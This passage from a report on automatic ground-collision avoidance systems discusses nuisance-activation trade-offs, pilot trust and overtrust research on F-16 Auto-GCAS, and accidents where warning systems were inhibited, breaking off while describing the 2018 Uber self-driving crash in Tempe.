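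Airliners had a milder version of this problem with TCAS, which tells crews to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. *Interim Reports Give TCAS Mixed Reviews* (Flight Safety Foundation, 1992) describes difficulties in its first large field trial, including advisories to aircraft that were already separated, alerts during parallel runway operations and encounters at high vertical speed. A system that extends an aircraft's present path can mistake a fast climb for a threat, even if the pilot is about to level off at the assigned altitude.

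**A single or weak fallback.** Even with perfect data, a monitor has to act early if its fallback is weak. In the example dive, the aircraft would lose about 800 metres of altitude in a 2 g pull-up instead of 210, so the pull-up would have to begin almost five seconds sooner.

Autopilots certified for civil aircraft generally command less than 2 g, according to LeClair and colleagues. This limit matters less in a slow aircraft, which loses little height while pulling up. Its main difficulty is climbing over what lies ahead, so extra escape routes help more than extra g. A system that can also turn left or right doesn't have to activate just because a straight climb is about to become impossible. In simulations by Hook and colleagues, the system used the straight climb in only 598 of 49,804 activations. If that had been its only manoeuvre, it would have activated at least as early in the other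 cases, and probably earlier in many of them.

### How the margins stack

Suppose the engineers working on the example dive allow for four uncertainties. The sizes of the allowances here are invented.

| Uncertainty | Extra height | Equivalent time |
|---|---|---|
| The map may be 30 metres too low | 30 m | 0.24 s |
| The navigation system may read 15 metres too high | 15 m | 0.12 s |
| The pull may start half a second late | 63 m | 0.50 s |
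| The aircraft may reach only 4 g instead of 5 g | 68 m | 0.55 s |
| **All four at once** | **176 m** | **1.41 s** |

None of these allowances looks excessive, but together they use nearly all of the 1.5 seconds pilots will tolerate, and the engineers have not yet allowed for wind or clearance above the ground.

Adding the allowances is the right method if the system must survive all four errors at once. If the errors are independent, they will rarely occur together, and engineers can instead take the square root of the sum of the squared allowances, which gives about 99 metres, or 0.8 seconds. But this margin is statistical and doesn't cover every combination. The errors may also share a cause. For example, an unexpectedly heavy load could both slow the start of the pull and weaken it.

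The NASA system had several margins of this kind. Its map showed the terrain as slightly too high, its predicted escape paths lay below the paths the simulated aircraft flew, and it required another 50 feet of clearance. In most activations the aircraft cleared the ground by more than those 50 feet. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025) defines a recovery as nuisance-free if it uses the maximum permitted control until the aircraft is closest to the ground, and if the clearance at that point is exactly the required minimum. By the second condition, most of the NASA system's recoveries started too early.

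### What happens when engineers move the threshold

Engineers can reduce early interventions by making the monitor wait longer, but it will then respond too late to more real hazards. This trade-off is less severe when the monitor is more accurate.

A hypothetical monitor estimates how far an escape path would clear the ground, with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 30 feet. It trips when the estimate falls below a chosen margin. The table compares an aircraft whose escape path would only just touch the ground with one whose path would clear it by 100 feet.

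| Margin | Chance of not tripping when the true clearance is zero | Chance of tripping when the true clearance is 100 feet |
|---|---|---|
| 30 feet | 16% | 1% |
| 50 feet | 5% | 5% |
| 70 feet | 1% | 16% |

These chances are for a single check. If the dive continued, the monitor would check again a moment later, so the first kind of error would usually make it trip late rather than not at all.

Changing the margin makes one error less likely and the other more likely. If the engineers instead halve the standard deviation to 15 feet and keep the 50-foot margin, the chance of each error drops to about 0.04 percent. Better maps, sensors and predictions therefore help more than a better choice of threshold, though they cost more.

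False trips can also cause crashes. LeClair and colleagues account for this with a risk ratio they took from the rules for airliner collision avoidance. The numerator is the number of collisions the system was never designed to prevent, plus those it tries and fails to prevent and those it causes. The denominator is the number of collisions that would happen without the system.

Suppose there would be 100 collisions without the system. With it, 10 are outside its design, 2 happen despite a recovery and 3 result from false trips, so the ratio is 0.15. If an earlier threshold prevents one more collision but causes three more, the ratio rises to 0.17, and the more cautious setting is the more dangerous one. (These numbers are invented too.)

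The ratio counts only collisions, so an activation that only spoils a manoeuvre doesn't affect it. LeClair and colleagues therefore propose separate limits on nuisance activations. Over mountains, they would aim for no more than one per 1,000 hours in cruise at 1,000 feet or more above the ground, and allow at most one per 10 hours in continuous flight at the minimum obstacle clearance.

Existing standards are much looser. The US standard for terrain warnings defines a zone in which a system must not alert, but at a descent rate of 2,000 feet per minute it still permits an alert 31 seconds before the last moment for recovery. In flight tests of an automatic system, every activation met this standard, including those the pilots called nuisances.

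### Why most trips can be false even when the monitor is good

Real hazards are rare, so even a small rate of false trips can produce far more of them than real ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hazard occurs in 1 of every 10,000 sorties, the monitor detects 98 percent of hazards, and it trips falsely in 1 percent of the sorties without one. Over a million sorties:

- 100 sorties have a real hazard, and the monitor trips in 98 of them.
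- 999,900 sorties have no hazard, and the monitor trips in 9,999 of them.

Only 98 of the 10,097 trips are real, or about 1 in 100, so most pilots who have experienced several trips will never have had one they needed.

Even perfect detection would add only two real trips and leave the proportion at about 1 in 100. For half of all trips to be real, the false-trip rate would have to fall about a hundredfold, to 1 in 10,000 sorties, which is as rare as the hazard. The layer may still be well worth having, since each of those 98 trips could save an aircraft, but a pilot can't see that from personal experience.

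### A system with 98 percent protection and two trips an hour

The FAA-funded study by Hook and colleagues is useful because it measured both protection and nuisance activations in the same system, though it used very different flights for each.

To measure protection, the researchers simulated a Cessna 172 over about 2,500 square miles of desert and mountains in southern California. They randomly varied the wind and the aircraft's speed, bank angle, heading and vertical speed. One autopilot flew the aircraft, often towards the ground, and a second took over when the safety system triggered a recovery. The system activated in 49,804 of 64,493 runs, and 771 of those activations ended in a crash. The 98.45 percent protection rate is the share of activations that did not end in a crash.

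The researchers excluded starting conditions in which the system would already have been commanding a recovery, because it would have had no fair chance. That makes sense for testing the algorithm, but a pilot might switch the system on, or leave an area where it is suppressed, when already in trouble. Many of the failures happened in steep mountains or near the aircraft's stalling speed, where it has little ability to climb. Right-turning climbs succeeded 98.8 percent of the time and left-turning climbs 96.6 percent. The researchers attribute the difference to poorer path predictions for left turns.

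The test for nuisance activations used recorded traffic from January to April 2021, covering 8,241 flights and 3,377 hours. The system would have activated 6,757 times, or about twice per flight hour. About 34 percent of flights would have had at least one activation, and about 4 percent would have had five or more. The average rate per flight hour is 20 times the limit LeClair and colleagues propose for continuous low flying in mountains, although their limit was not meant for aircraft practising landings.

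With these figures, the base-rate problem is much worse than in the invented example. US general aviation, which is mostly small private aircraft, had 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours in the FAA's 2019 baseline. Earlier research cited by Hook and colleagues found that ground-collision avoidance could prevent up to 26 percent of fatal accidents. At that upper limit, there is about one preventable fatal accident in 390,000 hours. At two activations an hour, pilots would experience nearly 800,000 activations for each preventable fatal accident. The true ratio would be lower across the whole country, because the recordings came from an area with a lot of flight training. An activation can also be useful even if no one would have died. But the ratio would have to fall by a factor of about 400,000 before half of the activations prevented a fatal accident.

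### Why airports were the worst places

The monitor has no data on the pilot's intentions, so it can't distinguish a normal landing from a collision with the ground until the last few seconds. Fighters fly low over open country, but most light aircraft get close to the ground mainly at airports, so the activations occurred there.

A few flights had so many activations because they included repeated practice landings, and one badly placed limit can cause an activation on every circuit.

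The suppression rectangles around runways removed only about half of the activations, leaving 1,819 of 3,482 in the March data. Most of these happened just outside the rectangles, often moments before the aircraft entered one. Others happened because noise in the satellite position data made an aircraft on the runway appear to be beside it.

The rectangles also don't prevent activations when a pilot lands outside them. On one training flight, the pilot practised an emergency landing away from any recorded runway, and the system would have activated as soon as the aircraft took off again. The researchers judged several of that flight's activations to be justified, so the 34 percent includes some activations that were not nuisances. In less than 1 percent of cases, the recorded altitude suddenly dropped to nearly zero because of a recording error that might not occur with the aircraft's own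 sensors.

Hook and colleagues suggest suppressing activations within a set distance of the nearest airstrip instead. This would prevent many false activations but leave low-flying aircraft unprotected over a larger area. Regulators and engineers face a similar choice with alerts about other aircraft. A US standards committee set up a team in response to the January 2025 collision between an airliner and a military aircraft at Washington's Reagan National Airport. NASA has since asked pilots about possible changes to a newer collision avoidance system's alerts at low altitude and around airports, as NASA's *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop* describes.

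### Whether later versions improved

The study tested version 3.3 R1 of NASA's software. Hook and colleagues called its nuisance-activation results marginally acceptable and recommended further tuning, possibly giving up some protection to reduce activations.

LeClair and colleagues reported better results from a build labelled MW 1.4, which they flew in a real light aircraft for 61.3 hours over 53 sorties. They described its nuisance level as low in cruise, at 500 feet and around airports. At the rate estimated from the recorded traffic, 61.3 hours of flying would have produced about 120 activations.

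This doesn't establish that the software improved. The two reports use different version labels and don't say which build came first. The flying differed too, since test pilots on planned sorties don't fly like students practising landings. The flight tests also exposed critical deficiencies in the software. Running both builds on the same recorded traffic would show whether the software improved, but neither team reported doing so.

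## How pilots and operators respond to false alarms and unwanted interventions

People who get many false alarms tend to respond to later alarms less often or more slowly, a pattern psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Researchers have found it repeatedly in the laboratory but less consistently in real workplaces. F-16 pilots seem to have reacted in the opposite way to Auto-GCAS, since their trust in the system rose over three years while a growing share of them experienced activations.

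Most of the research concerns alarms, which a person can ignore, but a pilot can stop an unwanted fly-up only by cancelling it or switching the system off.

### Cry-wolf experiments

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described the effect of false alarms in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers that they were about to receive an electric shock, called it off, and later announced another. He measured bodily signs of fear, such as heart rate, and found that people reacted less strongly to the second threat than to the first. But someone who feels calmer about a warning may still obey it.

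In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) measured how often people responded to alarms that were sometimes false. Students worked on a demanding task while alarms interrupted them, and the researchers made 25, 50 or 75 percent of the alarms true. About nine in ten participants responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true, so when a quarter were true, they responded to about a quarter. The others responded to nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

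Matching is a poor strategy when an ignored alarm can be very costly and the operator can't tell which alarms are true. Suppose that responding to any alarm costs 1 unit, ignoring a true one costs 100, and 25 percent of alarms are true. The average cost per alarm is then:

- 1 unit for someone who always responds
- 19 units for someone who matches (0.25 for the responses, plus 18.75 for the true alarms they ignore)
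- 25 units for someone who never responds

If ignoring a true alarm does 100 times as much harm as responding to an alarm, responding is the better choice whenever more than 1 alarm in 100 is true. The break-even share is the harm from responding divided by the harm from ignoring a true alarm. For a fly-up it is usually far lower, because a needless fly-up spoils a manoeuvre, while cancelling a necessary one can kill the pilot. Cancelling fly-ups in proportion to how often they had been needless would therefore be a serious mistake, unless the pilot could see that the ground was no danger.

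### Misuse, disuse, compliance and reliance

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), a review of earlier research and accidents, Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" to mean relying on automation too much and "disuse" to mean neglecting or underusing it. They identified false alarms as a common cause of disuse.

In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues define misuse a little differently, as relying on a system for something other than its intended purpose. By that definition, a pilot who flies lower because Auto-GCAS is on is misusing it, even if it works perfectly.

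Joachim Meyer drew a related distinction in *Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings* (2004) between compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance, which means assuming all is well when it is silent. False alarms would seem to reduce compliance, and missed hazards to reduce reliance. If so, a designer who accepted more false alarms in return for fewer misses would somewhat reduce operators' compliance but increase their reliance.

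In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) tested whether compliance (responding to an alarm) and reliance (trusting the aid when it is silent) are separate. They had 32 undergraduates perform a tracking task while monitoring a system for faults with the help of an automated aid. Some aids were prone to false alarms and others to misses. The miss-prone aid seemed to affect only reliance, as expected, but the false-alarm-prone aid reduced both compliance and reliance and hurt overall performance more.

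That result gives only indirect support to the Auto-GCAS designers' decision to rank avoiding nuisances above avoiding collisions. The participants were students with little at stake, using an aid that was new to them. The aid also only gave advice, so the two terms have to be adapted for a system that takes control.

| Behaviour | With a ground warning | With Auto-GCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | The pilot pulls up when warned | The pilot lets the fly-up finish |
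| Reliance | The pilot takes silence to mean that the ground is no danger | The pilot takes the absence of closing chevrons to mean the same |
| Disuse | The pilot ignores or silences the warning | The pilot cancels fly-ups out of habit or switches the system off |
| Misuse | The pilot stops looking out for terrain | The pilot flies lower, expecting a rescue |

Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled 20 studies in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* and found that people generally did better with an automated aid than without one if the aid was right at least about 70 percent of the time. That figure comes from aids that diagnose problems for a person, so it isn't a standard for a system that takes over an aircraft.

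### Field studies disagree

Air traffic controllers get an alert when two aircraft appear on course to pass too close to each other. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Wickens, Rice and colleagues examined nearly 500 of these alerts from US control centres. About 45 percent were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they were ignoring true ones or responding more slowly. In many cases, the controllers had already started to separate the aircraft before the alert.

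Tornado warnings seem to work differently. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared US tornadoes in areas with different records of false warnings. Deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher where the local share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher, though other differences between the areas could explain part of this.

One plausible explanation for the disagreement is that controllers can check an alert against the radar picture, while a family at home usually can't check a tornado warning until it is nearly too late. An F-16 pilot can be in either position, because a pilot diving at a target in clear weather can see the ground and judge whether a fly-up is needed, but a disoriented pilot at night can't.

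Older ground-warning systems in fighters also provide field evidence for the cry-wolf effect, since pilots learned to ignore them or turned them off. Those pilots could usually see that a warning was needless, but by turning the system off they also lost the rare warning they would have needed. The controller study doesn't cover this loss, because the controllers kept receiving alerts.

Trust can recover after a bad experience with automation. *The More You Know* (Kraus, 2019) reports two driving-simulator experiments in which participants rated their trust repeatedly during an automated drive. Trust grew over the first interactions, fell after a malfunction or after the car handed control back to the driver, and then recovered as the drive continued. These handovers gave control to the driver, whereas Auto-GCAS takes it from the pilot, and the ratings don't show whether a driver would have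 switched the system off. Still, they suggest that an isolated fault matters less if plenty of normal operation follows it.

### What test pilots said before Auto-GCAS entered service

ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a slide deck on military pilots and automation, describes pilots' initial "fierce resistance" to Auto-GCAS, despite the system's potential to save their lives.

The 15 test pilots who put avoidance of false alarms first among their reasons for trusting the system all worked with it at an experimental stage. They filled in an online questionnaire and then gave interviews of about 20 to 60 minutes, which Lyons and colleagues searched for common themes. The ranking therefore reflects the researchers' reading of the interviews, and no score shows how far avoiding false alarms ranked above the second reason, the system's reliability. The pilots also liked the chevrons and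 the familiarity of the fly-up.

Koltai and colleagues describe what appears to be the same group in more detail. The 14 men and one woman were between 28 and 65 years old and had worked with Auto-GCAS for a median of 2.5 years. Eleven of them graphed their trust in the system against how capable they thought it was. Most started out trusting it less than they thought its capability deserved, but with experience the gap narrowed until their trust was only slightly below that level.

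Koltai and colleagues treat that line as ideal calibration. But the pilots judged the system's capability themselves, so a pilot who overestimated the system and trusted it accordingly would also have fallen on the line. The graph shows that the pilots' trust matched their opinion of the system, but not whether that opinion was correct.

Most of the pilots were comfortable with automation at level 7 of a ten-level scale, where the computer does the whole job and then tells the human what it did. Level 10 leaves everything to the computer. The researchers acknowledge a likely bias, since people who help develop a system may think well of it. Many of these pilots also knew and respected the engineers, and some said this had raised their trust before they flew with the system.

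Some attitudes in the interviews could lead to disuse of Auto-GCAS even without nuisance fly-ups. Several pilots thought the system would be good for their colleagues but that they didn't need it themselves. A pilot who sees no personal benefit has little reason to tolerate any interference. The researchers also found an old belief among some decision makers that good pilots don't crash, expressed in the phrase "CFIT weeds out the weak" (CFIT is controlled flight into terrain).

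Rumours also damaged pilots' opinions of Auto-GCAS. One was that the system had failed to prevent a crash, when the aircraft didn't have it. Some pilots believed they had flown with Auto-GCAS when they had flown with a different system. Confusing acronyms and the project's long history probably contributed to these mistakes. When a system rarely activates, most pilots have to base their opinions of it on what others tell them, so a false rumour can matter as much as a nuisance activation.

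### The first survey of squadron pilots

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016), in *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology*, surveyed pilots who flew with the system in ordinary service. Of 495 operational F-16 pilots, 142 responded, or 29 percent. Only 17 of them, about 12 percent, had experienced an activation. The pilots gave their opinions on seven-point scales:

| What the pilots rated | Mean out of 7 |
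|---|---|
| Minimising nuisance | 5.95 |
| Working in combat | 5.52 |
| Reliability | 5.20 |

All three means are well above the scale's midpoint of 4. The pilots were more confident that the system would not interfere with their flying than that it was reliable. That makes sense if 125 of the 142 had never experienced an activation. Those pilots had good evidence from their own flying that the system rarely interfered, but no such evidence that it would save them in an emergency.

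The survey has two weaknesses as evidence on disuse. Pilots with strong views may have been more likely to respond, and the views of the 353 who did not respond are unknown. The survey also measured attitudes rather than behaviour. Even the items labelled "usage" concerned pilots' confidence in using the system, and a confident pilot can still switch it off for certain missions.

The timing of the survey is also unclear. A dissertation based on it places the responses one to three months after fielding, but gives inconsistent dates. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015), an Air Force news article from May of that year, says that the system joined the fleet in September 2014 and that the survey went out in April 2015, about seven months later. The two accounts can both be right only if many of the pilots' squadrons got the system early in 2015. In either case,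 the responses reflect pilots' first impressions of the system.

These impressions also followed good news about the system. Lachance mentions reports from February 2015, two months before the survey, that it had saved its first F-16, in Syria.

### Trust over three years

The survey was part of a longer study. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises its three yearly rounds of surveys and interviews, which covered about 500 F-16 pilots between 2015 and 2018.

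| Year of study | Pilots surveyed | Pilots interviewed | Trust in Auto-GCAS | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, moderate at best | About 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high and universal | About 34% |

The activation rate appears to be the share of pilots who had experienced at least one activation, since the first figure is close to the 12 percent in the survey. That share would grow as pilots spent more hours with the system. If activations alone destroyed trust, trust should have fallen, or pilots should at least have become divided over it. One pilot had predicted that a single false fly-up would lead pilots to switch the system off. That doesn't seem to have happened across the fleet, although many of these activations may have been needed or harmless.

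In the first year, pilots knew little about Auto-GCAS, and early errors left them unsure what to make of it. Lyons reports that it was important for pilots to know what caused an error and to have technical information about it. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports something similar from interviews that year. Pilots who blamed a fault on hardware could go on trusting the system. Overall, the researchers judged that pilots accepted the system well and trusted it to about the right degree, with some healthy scepticism.

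The turning point came in the second year, with the video of the unconscious student's rescue over Arizona. By the third year the video was, in Lyons's words, "kind of legendary", and Auto-GCAS was part of the pilots' training curriculum. Pilots had also been told to practise with the Pilot Activated Recovery System, which made the recovery manoeuvre familiar.

Nuisances continued, and in the second year pilots grew more concerned about a new kind, which Lyons does not describe. In the third year, while a fix was on its way, pilots understood the problem, could predict when it would occur and could take control themselves, and their trust remained high. This suggests that a predictable nuisance damages trust less than an unexplained one, at least when pilots believe engineers are working on it.

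It's hard to say how much the rescues, the training, the fix and the growing experience each contributed to the reported rise in trust, because they all came at around the same time and there was no comparison group without them. The number of pilots surveyed also fell by almost half. If pilots who disliked the system stopped answering, trust would have seemed to rise even if nobody had changed their mind. However, interviews with more than 100 pilots in the third year make it unlikely that widespread hostility went unnoticed.

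Trust also depended on nuisance activations being rare. A former member of the Air Force's 422nd test squadron told the military aviation site Fighter Sweep that the unit had seen three nuisance fly-ups in 1,000 flight hours. With so few events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 110 hours to one in 1,600. At three per 1,000 hours, a pilot who flies 200 hours a year would have one about every 20 months. The Auto-GCAS surveys show that pilots can accept rare nuisance activations, but they aren't evidence of how pilots would respond to the two activations an hour that Hook and colleagues estimated for light aircraft.

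The same pilot mentioned complaints that the system was too conservative in certain kinds of flying, particularly strafing, in which a pilot dives to fire the gun at a target on the ground. The squadron had one fly-up during strafing, which it attributed to rising terrain. Another F-16 test pilot told the site that the few unnecessary fly-ups he had experienced came from nearby aircraft in formation, steep dives or air-to-air manoeuvring. He found them "easily paddled off", meaning he could cancel them with a switch on the control stick.

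Being able to cancel a fly-up easily probably helps keep the system on, because a pilot who can cancel one bad fly-up in a moment doesn't need to switch off the protection for the whole flight. But cancelling can also become a habit, and none of the trust studies measured how often pilots cancelled a fly-up they needed.

### How often pilots switch the system off

Lyons reports that policies varied between units in the first year. Some flew with Auto-GCAS off, and pilots also turned it off for formation flying. He doesn't say how many units did this or for how long. His summaries of the second and third years don't mention the practice, which may mean it became less common, but rising trust in the system doesn't show that pilots used it more.

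Other squadrons required the system to be on. The student whom Auto-GCAS rescued over Arizona and his instructor told Edwards Air Force Base staff in 2016 that pilots in their squadron had a checklist item to make sure the system was on before takeoff, according to Thuloweit in *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor*. Under such a rule, whether the system is on depends less on the pilot's trust in it than on whether the squadron enforces the rule.

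A reliable measure of how often pilots switch the system off would have to come from aircraft data on the switch's position, broken down by mission. Interviews can't provide this, and pilots might not admit to switching off equipment that their squadron requires. An average over all flying hours could also be misleading, because pilots have the most reason to switch the system off near the ground.

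### Overtrust

A pilot can also trust the system too much. Three of the 15 test pilots told Koltai and colleagues that having Auto-GCAS would change how they flew, and one said he had already flown lower and more comfortably because of it. It is notable that any of them responded this way, since test pilots know the system's limits better than most pilots, but the 20 percent rate can't be generalized to all fighter pilots.

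The researchers connect this to the culture of fighter pilots, who try to use every tool they have to fly better. A system that lets a pilot fly 100 feet lower and feel just as safe can look like a combat advantage. Supporters of Auto-GCAS had also promoted it as an improvement in combat capability as well as safety, because combat systems are easier to fund.

Test pilots disagreed about whether the chevrons' usefulness in avoiding fly-ups outweighs the temptation they create to fly lower. Pilots who tested the system during development generally wanted the chevrons off by default, while those who tested it for operational use wanted them on.

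Later evidence gives some support to those who wanted the display chevrons off. Ho and colleagues unexpectedly found that the chevrons could change how pilots fly. By the third year of the study, pilots had made the chevrons part of strafing, both in training and in operations. This could make strafing safer if the chevrons remind pilots to pull out, but it could also lead pilots to wait longer before pulling out. The studies don't show which happened, because they don't report the heights at which pilots pulled out before and after they had the chevrons.

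Koltai and colleagues proposed testing this in a simulator. Some pilots would fly with the chevrons and others without, and the researchers would compare how far each group's altitude changed from its starting level. This would be more informative than further interviews, because pilots may not notice that they have started to fly lower.

In a laboratory study, *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers carry out several flight-related tasks at once while an automated system detected faults. Participants caught only about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, compared with about four in five when its reliability varied. They had no such difficulty when watching for faults was their only task, so the problem came from combining dependable automation with a heavy workload. Fighter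 pilots normally work under both conditions.

The same problem arises when automation does more of the flying. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) describes research on how a pilot should divide attention between monitoring an autopilot that manoeuvres the aircraft and managing the rest of the fight. Pilots waste attention on the autopilot if they trust it too little and may miss its mistakes if they trust it too much.

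A rough calculation shows how overtrust and switching off combine. If Auto-GCAS prevents 98 percent of ground collisions when it is on, and pilots have it off for 10 percent of their exposure to the danger, collisions fall to 11.8 percent of their former number. If pilots also take more risks and so get into danger twice as often, the figure doubles to 23.6 percent. They would have to get into danger more than eight times as often to cancel out the system's benefit.

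If pilots keep their new habits when the system is off, their risk on those flights is twice what it was before Auto-GCAS existed, which the average doesn't show. The 98 percent figure also may not hold for this bolder flying, because the designers based it on past accidents, in which pilots weren't relying on an automatic recovery.

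## Accidents in which a safety layer had been inhibited or set aside

This report has no figures for how often F-16 pilots switch Auto-GCAS off, so the most detailed evidence on what can happen after a safety layer is inhibited comes from accident investigations, most of them in civil aviation. Investigators can often work out who made the change, how long it lasted and what the missing system would have done. Most of the aviation systems in these cases only warned people and left the recovery to them, so they are closer to the ground warnings that fighters carried before Auto-GCAS than to Auto-GCAS itself.

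### Guam, 1997

Early on August 6, 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 approaching Guam descended too early and hit Nimitz Hill, about three miles from the airport. Of the 254 people on board, 228 died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, described the missing warning in *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000).

The system ran on the ground, in software attached to the air traffic control radar. It compared each aircraft's altitude with a safe minimum and alerted a controller, who then had to warn the crew. The FAA installed it at Guam in 1990 to cover everything within 55 nautical miles of the radar. Controllers found that many of its alerts were false, and in 1993 FAA technicians developed new software that suppressed all alerts within 54 nautical miles. The system then covered only a ring one nautical mile wide over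 the open Pacific, less than 4 percent of the original area.

The Guam control centre had asked for the change, and the FAA's regional office approved it. FAA representatives later described it as a temporary way to reduce nuisance warnings, but they could not document the specific reasons for it. The new software went into operation in February 1995 and was still running when the 747 crashed 30 months later.

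The FAA had several chances to notice the problem. In July 1995 its inspectors recorded that the system was inhibited, but they listed this as information only, because the agency had no established policy on how such systems should operate, and no one followed it up. That same month, FAA staff reviewed Guam's system as part of a national check of warning settings. In April 1996 a new version of the software went into operation with the same 54-mile inhibit. The report of a second inspection, in April 1997, did not mention the inhibit.

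After the crash, the FAA adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts and had the full system working again in 17 days.

The FAA also knew by then that inhibited areas could be dangerous. In 1989 a USAir Boeing 737 approaching Kansas City descended too low and struck four power cables. The controllers got no alert because the aircraft was inside an area where the FAA had suppressed alerts to reduce false ones. The NTSB asked the FAA to keep such areas as small as possible, and the FAA issued guidance saying so. The NTSB accepted this response and closed the matter in January 1994, the same month the FAA delivered the 54-mile inhibit to Guam.

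Investigators and FAA staff simulated the warning system with its original settings and found that it would have given a visual and audible alert 64 seconds before the Korean Air flight crashed. The approach controller would have had to pass the alert to the airport tower, and the tower controller would have had to radio the crew. The NTSB concluded that 64 seconds was enough time for the controllers to relay the alert and for the crew to avoid the hill.

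That conclusion is reasonable given the timing, but it is less certain that people would have acted on the warning. The approach controller had stopped watching the flight after handing it over to the tower. A separate radar system displayed a visual warning about six seconds before impact, and no one acted on it. An audible alarm a minute earlier would have been harder to miss. But the captain had failed to react properly to the aircraft's height callouts and to the first officer's call to abandon the landing, so he might not have responded to the tower in time.

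The NTSB gave the crew's errors as the probable cause, and the FAA's "intentional inhibition" and inadequate management of the warning system as contributing factors. *Boeing 747-300*, the FAA's own account of the accident, attributes the inhibition to "reliability concerns".

People can also disable an alarm without touching the software. In October 1996 a small aircraft crashed in Maryland, killing the pilot and two passengers, after the system at the Washington approach control centre had generated four low-altitude alerts. None of the controllers remembered hearing an alert. An investigator found that someone had covered the radar room's only alarm speaker with heavy paper and what looked like masking tape. The NTSB does not identify who did it or why, so nuisance alarms are the most likely explanation but not a confirmed one.

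### Ketchikan, 2015, and Togiak, 2016

Two crashes in Alaska involved aircraft equipped with a terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS), which gives spoken and visual alerts when the aircraft gets too close to the ground. The standard for their class of equipment required an alert below 700 feet above the ground in cruise, but other rules allowed the same flights to cruise as low as 500 feet. A pilot could therefore fly at a legal height and set off alerts continuously, even though the equipment was working as designed.

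On June 25, 2015, a floatplane operated by Promech Air was carrying cruise-ship passengers back to Ketchikan when it hit a mountain in cloud, killing the pilot and all eight passengers. According to the NTSB's *Collision with Terrain, Promech Air, Inc., de Havilland DHC-3, N270PA, Ketchikan, Alaska* (2017), the usual route passed two nearly identical mountains before turning west, but the pilot turned after the first. The aircraft then flew for about 30 seconds at 1,400 to 1,500 feet towards a 1,900-foot mountain before the pilot pulled up sharply, two seconds before impact.

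The switch for the terrain alerts was set to "inhibit". Plane & Pilot reports that a photograph from a passenger's camera showed it in that position during the flight, so the impact can't have moved it there. Several of the company's pilots told investigators that frequent nuisance alerts had led them to inhibit the system. AVweb's *TAWS Turned Off Before Crash* describes inhibiting it as common practice in mountainous terrain.

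The NTSB listed nuisance alerts among the safety issues in the case but did not include the inhibited alerts in the probable cause. It blamed the pilot's decision to keep flying by sight into cloud, and a company culture that tacitly accepted flying in dangerous weather. The pilot had flown air tours in the region for less than two months. He was also under pressure to get back, because at 12:30 his passengers were due on their ship and he was scheduled to fly another tour.

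On October 2, 2016, a Cessna operated by Hageland Aviation Services hit a ridge near Togiak, killing both pilots and the only passenger. According to the NTSB's *Collision with Terrain, Hageland Aviation Services, Inc., dba Ravn Connect Flight 3153* (2018), the aircraft cruised 500 to 700 feet above the ground for most of the flight. In the last four minutes it climbed towards the ridge, probably entered cloud, and hit the slope at about 2,300 feet above sea level.

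The Cessna had no cockpit recorder, so investigators had to infer the position of its inhibit switch. They simulated the terrain system along an estimated flight path and found that it would have given continuous alerts for most of the flight. They concluded that the crew had probably inhibited the alerts for most or all of the journey. This evidence is weaker than the photograph from Ketchikan, but the conclusion is plausible because few crews would tolerate continuous alerts that they could switch off.

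Hageland let its pilots inhibit the alerts, sometimes against the manufacturer's recommendations, and had no published policy on the practice. It also gave no guidance on when to turn the alerts back on. The NTSB listed both failings as contributing factors, along with weaknesses in training and FAA oversight. It determined that the probable cause was the crew's decision to continue into worsening visibility and their failure to climb immediately when they lost sight of the ground.

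The NTSB therefore gave the inhibit more weight at Togiak than at Ketchikan, although the mismatch between the rules was the same in both accidents and the evidence about the switch was weaker at Togiak. Hageland openly permitted the practice, which may explain the difference. "Contributing" is a judgement about responsibility and doesn't measure how much the inhibit raised the risk.

The alerts also might not have saved the Togiak crew. If they had left the system on, they would have heard alerts for much of the flight before the one warning of the ridge. In slides on the accident, the NTSB (2018) acknowledged that frequent nuisance alerts could make pilots take valid ones less seriously. The crew needed a system that stayed quiet at 500 feet over flat ground and sounded as they approached the ridge, but the switch only let them choose between constant alerts and none.

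### Tempe, 2018

The civil case closest to Auto-GCAS is a road accident, because the inhibited systems would have acted on their own. On March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was at the wheel. The NTSB published its report on the crash in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It discarded its record of her earlier movement each time the classification changed, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. It identified an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second.

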